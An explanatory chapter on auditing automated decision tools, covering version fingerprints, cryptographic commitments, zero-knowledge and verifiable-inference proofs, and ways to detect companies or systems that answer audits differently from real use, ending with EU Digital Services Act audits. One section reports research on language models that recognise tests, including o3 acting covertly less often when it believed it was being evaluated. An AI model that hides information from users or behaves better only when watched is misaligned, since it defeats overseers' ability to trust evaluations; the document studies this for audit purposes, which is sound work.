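Even without intending fraud, an employer can end up using a different version of its tool from the one the auditor tested. Kroll and colleagues give the example of American voting machines. Many jurisdictions require certified software, but polling places have often run newer, uncertified versions to get a bug fix or an extra feature. Last-minute updates in Ohio led to a lawsuit around the 2012 presidential election. The certificate for the old version may still be accurate, but it doesn't cover the software being used to count the votes.

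### Records, re-runs and escrow

Most software teams keep a version record, which lists each version of a program and when it was in use. For an audit, each entry should include a fingerprint of the files, calculated with a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different result. The auditor can fingerprint the files she tested and look for a match in the record. The files have to include the model's weights, settings and cut-off as well as the code, because editing any of them could change who gets an interview.

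A decision log records the time, system version, inputs and outcome for each applicant. If the auditor tested version 12 and the log lists 8,200 decisions by version 12 and 1,800 by version 13, her opinion covers 82% of the decisions.

An employer could edit its own log. To make this harder, each entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it, and the employer can send the auditor the latest fingerprint every evening. Changing an old entry would then change every later fingerprint, so the log would no longer match the fingerprints the auditor already has. But the auditor still couldn't tell whether an entry was true when the employer wrote it.

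The auditor can test the log by re-running past decisions. She picks 60 at random, runs their recorded inputs through the archived version and compares the outcomes with those in the log. If all 60 match, probably fewer than 5% of the logged decisions would come out differently on the archived version. A substitute that disagreed with the audited version in only 2% of cases would still have a 30% chance of matching all 60, so she should compare exact scores if the log includes them.

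Re-running works only if the employer kept everything that affected the result, which Amsterdam had not done for its welfare model. With escrow, an independent firm holds a copy of the code, weights and settings, and releases it under agreed conditions, such as a court order. The employer then can't lose or alter that copy. But the employer could deposit one version and use another, so the auditor still has to compare the deposited files with the ones that are running.

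### Committing to a rule

A commitment lets a company fix a secret rule in advance without giving anyone a copy. Suppose an employer's rule is "Interview everyone who scores 60 or more". The employer adds a long random string to the end of this sentence, calculates the SHA-256 fingerprint of the whole text and publishes the fingerprint in a newspaper. It keeps the rule and the string secret.

A year later, a rejected applicant sues, and the court orders the employer to reveal both. Anyone can now recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the newspaper. If the employer had raised the cut-off to 65 and handed over the new rule, the fingerprints wouldn't match. To cheat, it would need two different texts with the same fingerprint, and finding them would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

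The random string keeps the rule secret. Without it, an applicant could calculate the fingerprint for a cut-off of 1, then 2, and so on, until one matched.

A mismatch proves only that the employer didn't produce the text it committed to. It doesn't reveal the original rule or who changed it. The employer could also claim to have lost the string. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could then assume the worst about the missing rule, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

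### Proving a decision without revealing the rule

Opening a commitment reveals the rule, which a tax agency, for example, may have good reason to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. In a simple example, a colour-blind friend thinks your red ball and green ball are identical. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers she can be confident that the balls differ, though she still doesn't know which is red.

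Proofs about software apply the same idea to a calculation. In one common method, the company writes out every step in a large table of numbers and commits to it. Each number must follow from others by a fixed rule, such as "this cell is the sum of those two". The company then proves, without revealing the secret numbers, that the rules hold throughout the table.

Under the scheme Kroll and colleagues propose, a benefits agency would first publish a commitment to its decision rule. For each claimant, it would then publish commitments to her data and to the decision, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. If every proof refers to the same rule commitment, the agency must have used one rule for everyone. And if it published that commitment before it received any claims, it can't have written the rule to target a particular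 person.

The claimant must be able to open the commitments to her own data and decision. Otherwise the agency could prove that its rule approved her and still send her a rejection letter.

The agency can also prove things about the rule itself, for instance that a decision would have been the same if the claimant's sex had been different. Kroll and colleagues call consistent use of a rule fixed in advance "procedural regularity", and they say it doesn't make the rule a good one.

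### The visa lottery

Each year the US State Department holds a lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas. It groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order and selects people from the top of each list, subject to later screening. Some applicants suspect that the department favours people who have helped the US government, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who believe this. The department announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors.

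Publishing the code wouldn't settle these suspicions. The program takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again gives different winners. A dishonest official could run it repeatedly until he liked the result. If his friend had a one-in-100 chance of winning, the official would need about 100 runs on average to get a result in which the friend won, which could take minutes. The department can't publish the full list of applicants, because many don't want anyone to know they applied.

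To make the lottery repeatable, Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random numbers from one starting number, called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so anyone with the seed and the applications can repeat the lottery.

The department mustn't be able to choose the seed. One version of the proposal combines three things:

- a number the department publishes before anyone applies
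- a number drawn at a public ceremony, as in a state lottery
- a fingerprint of each person's application.

The ceremony should come after applications close, so that nobody can tailor an application to the result. Because each applicant's place depends on a fingerprint of her own application, the department can't help a friend by reordering the applications.

Public draws can be biased or rigged. The 1969 lottery that selected American men for military service by birthday was biased towards certain months, and an employee of a US lottery association went to prison after installing software that helped him buy winning tickets. Combining several sources helps because the result is unpredictable as long as one of them is random and independent of the others.

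The department would also commit to its program and to all the applications, and prove in zero knowledge that together they produced the announced winners. An oversight body would still have to check that the program follows the law. Kroll and colleagues admit that it is harder to show that every application came from a real person. An official could add invented applicants and give any places they win to his friends. Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting, which must prevent invented votes.

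### Proofs for machine-learning models

A lottery is a short program, but a machine-learning model may need billions of calculations for each decision. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that works for small models. A company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and the model, and the company returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

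The researchers tested image classifiers and a simple film recommender. For one image classifier, proving a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. They estimate that a company could prove its whole training process for as little as $282 if it accepted a loss of up to 1% in accuracy.

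The cost of an audit depended on the question. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a film meant estimating the film's place in the ranking from a random sample, which cost $0.42 for accuracy within five percentage points and $10.59 for accuracy within one. Finding out how recommendations would change under different training meant proving the training twice, which cost $8,456. Checking the training data for copyrighted images, or for how it represented demographic groups, cost $108. That test used pictures of flowers, so it measured the cost of the calculation and not how a system treated anyone.

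Other researchers have proved properties closer to those in a hiring audit. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can prove a secret model's score on a test of accuracy or bias. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint while keeping the tree and the data secret.

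Proofs have become much faster. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a system called zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove one result from a well-known image classifier, and a later system, zkPyTorch, took 2.2 seconds. Proving a language model's output is harder because these models are much larger. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* described proofs for models with tens of billions of weights as computationally prohibitive. By November, Solberg had proved the output of a model with 32 billion weights (*Sable*, 2026).

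The table gives some results for language models. A token is a word or part of a word. The systems ran on different hardware and produced proofs for texts of different lengths, so their times aren't directly comparable.

| System | Weights in the model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | Yes |
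| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a prompt of 1,024 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The proving time for FlashProve, which Anthropic built, comes from *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that checking a proof takes about 21 seconds. By default FlashProve proves only one token, but that could be enough for a tool whose decision is a single word, such as "interview" or "reject".

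Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, the company behind Sable, and measured Sable's performance himself. He puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. An employer using a model of that size could commit to all its applications and decisions, and the auditor could then ask for proofs of 60 decisions chosen at random. The computing for all 60 would cost less than $4. If every proof were valid, she could conclude that the committed model had probably made at least 95% of the decisions.

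However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and someone who collected about 20,000 of them could work out the model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. The proof for one 4,096-token text is also large, at about 135 megabytes.

Sable does deal with repeated runs. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an employer could rerun the model until it rejected a particular applicant. Sable calculates the random choices from a seed that the server can't choose, much as in the redesigned visa lottery. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random choices.

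Both systems also change the model slightly. Language models normally use arithmetic that can give slightly different results on different runs, so Sable and FlashProve replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The proofs cover the whole-number version, so an auditor should test that version and the employer has to use it for real decisions.

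Companies have been slow to offer such proofs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold them, and judged their cost orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. That judgment may be too pessimistic for an audit of a few dozen decisions. But few companies would want to prove every answer, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

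### What a proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof covers only the property the company states and the data it commits to. An employer that leaves rejected women out of its applicant data can still give a valid proof of a misleading impact ratio. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit can't protect against someone who tampers with the training data before the company commits to it. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), which some companies would rather keep secret.

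The auditor therefore still has to check the committed file against outside evidence, as she would with any employer's records. Applicants can help by checking that the commitments to their own data match what they submitted.

Each proof also applies to only one version of the model. An employer that retrains its tool weekly would need a new commitment each time, and new proofs of any properties it had claimed for the old version. Some systems adjust their weights after every decision, and Kroll and colleagues note that any disclosure about such a system is immediately out of date. They also admit that machine learning causes problems for their own scheme, because nobody writes the decision rule directly.

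A company could keep its training method fixed and prove that the method always enforces a given property, as Confidential-PROFITT does for decision trees. This would suit a constraint that can be written as a formula, such as a maximum gap in selection rates. It wouldn't help an auditor find out whether last week's retraining caused a problem nobody had thought to rule out.

### Cheaper checks on a hosted model

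Many employers send each job application over the internet to a company that runs the model for them. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that such a company can save money by substituting a cheaper model. An auditor with her own copy of the right model, perhaps from escrow, can send the same text to the company and to her copy and compare the answers.

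Solberg's measurements give an idea of how well this could work. A common way to make a model cheaper to run is to store each weight less precisely, in 8 bits instead of 16. When Solberg did this to Qwen3-32B, an open language model, the compressed version's most likely next token matched the original's at 94.8% of positions.

Suppose an honest host disagrees with the auditor's copy at 1% of positions because of rounding. The auditor compares 300 positions from unrelated texts and raises an alarm if at least eight differ. She would wrongly accuse an honest host about 1% of the time and miss the compressed model about 1% of the time. With only 50 positions and an alarm at two or more differences, the rate of false accusations would rise to about 9% and the rate of misses to about 26%.

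This test works best when the substitute differs from the original on ordinary text. If somebody had altered a model only in how it rated women's career breaks, the two versions might produce the same output for every encyclopedia article the auditor tried. She should therefore include applications like the ones the tool is used to assess. The test also assumes that the host treats her queries like everyone else's.

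Other methods check the calculation without proving all of it. In Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues, the server does the large multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. The customer's computer does the rest and checks the server's results using random combinations of them. This adds almost nothing to the server's work, and a laptop can check a 400-billion-weight model while producing 7 to 15 tokens per second. But the model's weights must be public.

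The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also works when the customer has only a commitment to the weights. The host commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals some of them. The customer can check these in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method needs much less computation because the host doesn't prove the parts it isn't asked to reveal. A check that covered 1% of the steps would therefore miss a single falsified step 99% of the time. The host also has to reveal some of its weights.

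With hardware attestation, the auditor relies on the maker of a computer chip. The chip runs the model in a protected area that the host's staff are not supposed to be able to read or alter. It calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version she tested. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes this for public agencies, so that an appeal board could confirm which model had scored an application.

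Attestation is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but Merbaum and colleagues warn that its guarantees may not always hold in practice. An auditor can't give it an error rate like the 1% in the test above, because its failures aren't random. An attacker who extracts the chip's key can sign any number of false fingerprints. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends attestation where people are willing to trust the hardware, and full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where they aren't. For systems that make decisions in a constant stream, it recommends proving only a sample.

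A signature from the chip also covers only what the chip did. An employer could run the audited model on that chip for half the applicants and use something else for the rest. To prevent this, the rules could require every decision letter to include a signature that the applicant can check.

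## Detecting a system that behaves differently when audited

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported emissions measured from three diesel cars on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so ordinary driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' higher emissions there. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

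The researchers found the problem by measuring the cars in ordinary use. More laboratory tests wouldn't have helped, because the cars would have passed those too. An auditor of decision software faces the same difficulty if the company gives her answers that differ from how the system treats real cases, which is called audit manipulation. Even if her calculations are correct, they describe only the answers she received.

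### What the answers leave open

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) show how to measure the risk that a company could answer an auditor's queries and later switch to a different rule. The new rule must agree with every answer already given, since the auditor could ask the same questions again. They therefore measure how much the fairness gap can still differ among all the rules that fit those answers.

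The auditor starts by learning what kind of rule the company uses, for instance a single cut-off. After each answer, she crosses out every rule of that kind that is inconsistent with it. She then finds the highest and lowest gaps possible under the remaining rules, counting a gap as negative if it favours the other group. If these two gaps are 4 points apart, an estimate halfway between them is within 2 points of the true gap, whichever remaining rule the company uses.

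An auditor can identify a simple rule with a few queries. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score, a whole number from 1 to 100, reaches a secret cut-off of 60. The auditor submits an application with a score of 50, and the lender rejects it, so the cut-off must be above 50. She tries 75, which the lender approves, and keeps halving the remaining range with 62, 56, 59, 61 and 60. She now knows that the lender rejects 59 and approves 60, so the cut-off must be 60, and the lender can't move it in either direction without contradicting one of its seven answers. If she also knows how men's and women's scores are distributed, she can calculate the exact gap between their approval rates.

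Now suppose the lender's rule can decide each applicant profile separately. There are 1,000 equally common profiles, 500 of men and 500 of women. The auditor queries 50 of each, and the lender approves 25 men and 25 women, so she sees no gap in approval rates. But a rule that fits all 100 answers could approve the other 450 men and reject the other 450 women. It would approve 475 of the 500 men (95%) and 25 of the 500 women (5%), a gap of 90 points. The opposite rule would fit equally well and favour women by 90 points.

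Choosing the 100 profiles more cleverly wouldn't narrow this range. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that when any rule is possible, the range depends only on the share of each group the auditor has queried:

range = 2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried)

Here that is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 points, the distance from 90 points one way to 90 points the other. To guarantee an estimate within 20 points, the auditor would have to query 800 of the 1,000 profiles. In a similar example from Yan and Zhang, a small random sample is enough to estimate the gap of a rule that stays the same, however many profiles there are. If the rule can change afterwards, the auditor has to query more than half of the profiles.

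### Fixing the rule first

The ordinary formula for sampling error doesn't apply if the lender can choose its rule after seeing the auditor's queries, because the formula assumes that the lender settled the rule before she drew the sample. For her 100 queries, the formula would give a much smaller margin, at most about 20 points either way with 95% confidence.

The formula holds again if the lender commits to its rule before the auditor draws her 100 profiles at random, because it then cannot know which profiles she will check. If the committed rule approved 95% of men and 5% of women, she would expect about 47 or 48 approvals among her 50 men and two or three among her 50 women. The chance of seeing no gap would be effectively zero.

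The commitment works only if the lender proves that its answers came from the committed rule and uses that rule for real applicants. The lender must also publish the commitment before the auditor sends her list of profiles. Otherwise, the possible error returns to 90 points.

### Why flexible models are harder to audit

Real models fall between the single cut-off and the rule that treats everyone separately. Yan and Zhang describe scoring formulas that add up weighted facts about a person. Under certain assumptions about the applicants, the number of queries an auditor needs grows with the number of facts, and only slowly with the precision she wants. For rules in general, they proved that finding the best series of queries is computationally intractable, and so is approximating how many she needs. Their faster method comes reasonably close, but it has to retrain a stand-in model repeatedly,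 which would take a lot of computation for a large neural network.

Godinot and colleagues measured how the problem grows with a model's flexibility, which they defined as how well that type of model can learn randomly assigned labels. A model that can learn random labels can learn almost any pattern, so an auditor who sees its answers about some people learns little about how it treats others.

The researchers tried 500 versions of four common types of model on three datasets: school results, incomes and the COMPAS records. In each case, the simulated auditor queried a random tenth of the people. The more flexible the model, the wider the range of gaps consistent with the answers she received. For the most flexible models of school results and incomes, the range was close to the maximum, so the audit established almost nothing about the people she hadn't queried. The effect was smaller for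 COMPAS, where none of the models could fit random labels well.

A company would usually lose little accuracy by choosing a model that is hard to audit. In most of the tests, the hardest version to audit was less than one percentage point behind the most accurate version of the same type. But on the two larger datasets, the versions that predicted new cases best were easy to audit, so an auditor could ask a company why it chose a much more flexible model than it needed. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access or require certificates such as cryptographic proofs.

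### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor may also be able to recognize an implausible set of answers. Suppose she is checking a filter that removes harmful posts, and she has collected 500 posts that clearly should be kept or removed. If the filter's answers suddenly look fair but are wrong about many of these posts, the company may have altered the answers.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works only if the auditor keeps her collection of posts private. If she uses a public dataset, the company can find answers that look both fair and accurate on it. Keeping the collection private conflicts with the usual wish to publish everything about an audit. As a compromise, the auditor could publish a cryptographic commitment to her collection beforehand and release the posts after the company has answered.

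Even a private collection does not fully prevent concealment. In tests on census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could typically conceal a gap of 10 to 20 points, often the model's entire gap, depending on how many errors the auditor tolerated. The auditor has to tolerate some errors because the honest models in these tests were wrong in roughly 10% to 20% of cases.

When the task was easy, deciding whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor's sample grew to 5,000 queries. Honest models perform similarly on that task, so unusual errors stand out. On the other tasks, including predicting whether people in Minnesota had jobs, a company could still hide part of the gap.

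These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers set the auditor's limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained. In practice, a limit that strict could also flag an honest company whose model was slightly less accurate. A looser limit would avoid some false accusations but let a company hide more.

### Unannounced and hidden queries

The simplest defence is not to tell the company when the audit is happening. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, regulators currently have to notify platforms in advance. An unannounced auditor could submit test applications from different addresses over several months. She should send them one at a time, because a company that receives the whole set at once can see what she is testing before it answers.

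Unannounced tests are slow and possible only where members of the public can submit cases. They also face the same legal barriers as other outside tests, unless the legislature gives auditors permission. The test cases have to look real. Two hundred applications identical except for the name would be easy to notice, so the auditor may have to vary other details and accept a less precise comparison.

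Real searches can also reveal an auditor's identity. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then searched for the same terms and deleted what it found. The regulators would have seen fewer scams in their searches without learning how many remained elsewhere.

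The 2026 paper proposes a way to hide the auditor's queries from a company that knows it is being audited. The auditor and the company first agree on a long list of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching items from a database without revealing which ones. The company therefore can't concentrate on making those cases look fair.

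She also includes some check queries whose real answers she already knows, perhaps because she submitted them earlier through the public website. If any of these answers has changed, she has caught the company. When it has altered a share s of its answers and she has k check queries, her chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − 0.8s)^k

The 0.8 reflects the researchers' assumption that the company fails to recognise a check query 80% of the time.

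One calculation of the chance of detection considers a company that wants to hide half of its fairness gap from an auditor with 50 check queries. The company answered twice as many cases as the auditor examined.

| Dataset and groups | Original gap | Smaller group's share of cases | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 34% | 68% | 90% |
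| COMPAS, sex | 14.8 points | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 2.8 points | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, language | 0.8 points | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

A system that changes its answers when audited is hardest to detect when the gap between groups is small or one group is much smaller than the other, because a few altered answers are then enough to change the result. In an audit of 400 cases split equally between two groups, for example, altering two answers can hide a one-point gap. Choosing equal numbers from each group makes a gap harder to hide, but the auditor then has to find enough people in the smaller group.

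The improvement from hiding the queries is probably smaller than the table suggests. The 90% in the first row applies if the company alters 156 of its 2,778 answers, enough to remove the whole gap. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, about 95 alterations would be enough to pass four times out of five. The auditor's chance of detecting them would be about 75%, only slightly better than in an ordinary audit.

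The method needs little computing time. Retrieving one answer takes about a millisecond from a small database and less than four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one. The harder part is agreeing on a representative list and obtaining the check answers from a source the company doesn't control. The company sees the full list, so it could still treat everyone on it more fairly than people who aren't on it.

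### Comparing audit answers with real decisions

To check whether a system behaves differently when audited, an auditor can compare its answers during the audit with its decisions about real people. Suppose an employer's log shows that its hiring tool selected 45% of men and 33% of women last year. When the auditor resubmits the same applications, the tool selects 40% of men and 39% of women. Differences between applicants can't explain the change, because the applications are the same. Either the employer has updated the tool or the tool is treating the auditor's queries differently, and the version record should show which.

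The employer could have altered the log as well, so the auditor should ask some applicants for their original decision letters. This takes time, and some applicants won't reply. She also needs permission to read their personal data. If the tool's results vary from run to run, she has to find out how often the same application normally gets different results before she treats a mismatch as suspicious.

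*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that gives auditors a special channel for queries while the public uses an ordinary website. The paper proves that an auditor who uses only that channel can't detect a company that makes its answers there look fair. To find a discrepancy, she has to compare those answers with what the public sees, though she can't always match the two sets of records exactly.

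The public website might not record an applicant's sex, so the auditor may have to guess it from the first name. Wrong guesses produce mismatches even when the company is honest. She therefore works out how many mismatches to expect and raises an alarm only if there are significantly more. The company mustn't supply the expected error rate, because it could overstate the rate to make suspicious mismatches look normal.

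The researchers simulated such an audit with income data and a method of guessing sex that was right 94.2% of the time. The simulated company's model had an impact ratio of 0.24, but the company altered its audit answers just enough to appear to pass the four-fifths rule. They report that an auditor who used 127 of her 750 queries for comparisons had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. Using more queries for comparisons makes detection more reliable but leaves fewer for measuring the impact ratio, so that estimate becomes less precise.

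Such comparisons have already revealed problems. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official research channel differed from what users saw. Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently during a study of political polarisation that Meta had helped to run than it had before the study. Neither discrepancy proves that anyone meant to deceive the researchers, since software also contains errors and companies change it for other reasons. But whatever the cause, either discrepancy could make conclusions about ordinary use wrong.

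An auditor with deeper access can also look for substituted answers in a model's hidden layers, though the probes Goyal and colleagues tested detected them only moderately well.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently during an audit even if its developer has not tried to deceive anyone. Test cases often have an artificial style or an unlikely scenario, and the model's training data may include descriptions of similar tests. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

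In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from ordinary use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and people reached 0.92. Both did better when the transcript showed a model using software tools to carry out a task than when it showed a chat.

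There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding relevant information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that it acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

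A reassuring result can be nearly useless if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it may be in a test. Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 described a preliminary assessment by Apollo Research. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this, Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues cited evaluation awareness as a reason to study manipulated audits.

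Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 random test cases to a language model that screens benefit claims, and finds no failures. She would normally conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But if the model recognises 80% of the cases as tests and is more careful with them, only the other 600 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 0.5%. If it recognises every case, her result sets no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. She can't reliably discard the recognised cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

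A commitment doesn't solve this problem, because a model can behave differently when audited even if its weights stay the same. The auditor can make her tests more realistic, ideally by using past claims with the names changed. She can also run several versions of a test, from obviously artificial to nearly indistinguishable from a real claim. If the model fails more often as the tests become more realistic, she shouldn't assume that the failure rate on the artificial ones applies to real claimants. To check the failure rate in ordinary use, she would have to examine a random sample of the agency's real decisions, which she can do only after the model has started making them.

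## Reporting the result and making it count

Most people affected by an automated decision will see the auditor's report, or more often the company's one-line summary of it, but never her data. She therefore has to word her conclusion so that it is hard to misuse.

### What a usable report contains

Suppose an employer claims that its hiring tool selects women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men. The auditor draws 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random from the applicants the tool assessed, and checks each outcome against the email the applicant received. The tool selected 480 of the men and 430 of the women. Her report should cover at least these points:

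| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool selects women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men |
| Criterion | An impact ratio of at least 0.8, where "selected" means invited to interview, agreed before the auditor saw any results |
| System | Version 12, with its fingerprint and a cut-off score of 60 |
| People and period | Everyone who applied for a sales job from January to June 2026 |
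| Access | An export from the hiring system and the decision emails; the employer refused to share the training data |
| Tests | A random sample of 2,000 applicants, each checked against the email |
| Result and uncertainty | An impact ratio of 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Assurance | Reasonable |
| What would void the conclusion | A new model or cut-off, use for other jobs, or evidence that the export left people out |

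A sound conclusion from this result would be:

> Version 12 met the criterion for people who applied for sales jobs from January to June 2026. We estimate that it selected women at 90% of the rate for men, and the true figure is probably between 81% and 99%. We did not examine race, later versions or the reasons for the difference.

The employer might prefer this:

> An independent audit has confirmed that our hiring tool is free of gender bias.

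The employer's wording contradicts the evidence. The confidence interval excludes 100%, so the tool probably selected women less often than men. The wording also omits the tool's version and the date, so the employer could leave it on its website long after replacing the tool.

The confidence interval and the level of assurance cover different risks. The interval allows only for chance in drawing the sample. It would be just as narrow if the employer had deleted the records of 500 rejected women from the export beforehand. The level of assurance reflects how hard the auditor looked for problems of that kind. If she had accepted the export without checking it, she could have calculated the same interval but shouldn't have offered reasonable assurance.

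When a company refuses access to something the auditor needs, she should state that she couldn't reach a conclusion, which is different from finding that the company failed. European audits of online platforms have not always distinguished between the two.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. There were 28 such services by the end of August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The auditor checks whether the service has met duties ranging from giving users a point of contact to assessing "systemic risks", such as harm to children or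 elections.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. The auditor must reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance. A "positive" conclusion means the company complied, and a "negative" one means it didn't. "Positive with comments" means it complied but could improve something, such as its record-keeping. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The European Ombudsman notes that companies must publish the reports within three months of receiving them.

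In a Digital Services Act audit, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of 23 services had a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. If a service had 75 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would have a 99% chance of a negative overall opinion. Readers can therefore learn much more from the individual conclusions. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system is improving.

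The overall opinions are also inconsistent. The Commission was investigating X, Facebook and Instagram, and their auditors declined to reach conclusions on the duties under investigation. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion for this reason, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions might think X had failed its audit and the other two hadn't.

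### What the auditors checked

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds most of the audits unambitious. In its Facebook audit, EY usually copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Meta's own definition of any vague term. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation.

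The law entitles users to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember when a user had chosen one. The auditor, EY, didn't mention the problem, partly because it had never set out what a real choice would require.

Holznagel argues that an auditor who adopts the company's definitions is only checking whether the company meets its own standards. The auditors have a partial defence, because the Commission's rules tell them to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. But the rules also invite them to comment on those benchmarks, and EY could have pointed out that a choice is of little use if the platform doesn't save it.

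Without shared criteria, a pass from one auditor may not mean the same as a pass from another. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms popular with influencers. These platforms must let influencers label paid posts as advertising. All eight passed, though their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

The testing was often thin as well. EY said it checked that Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission", but didn't explain whether it had tried different kinds of report or account. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Its ground was that algorithms can be biased or fail to work as intended, but that risk is a good reason to audit them. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG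 and Deloitte.

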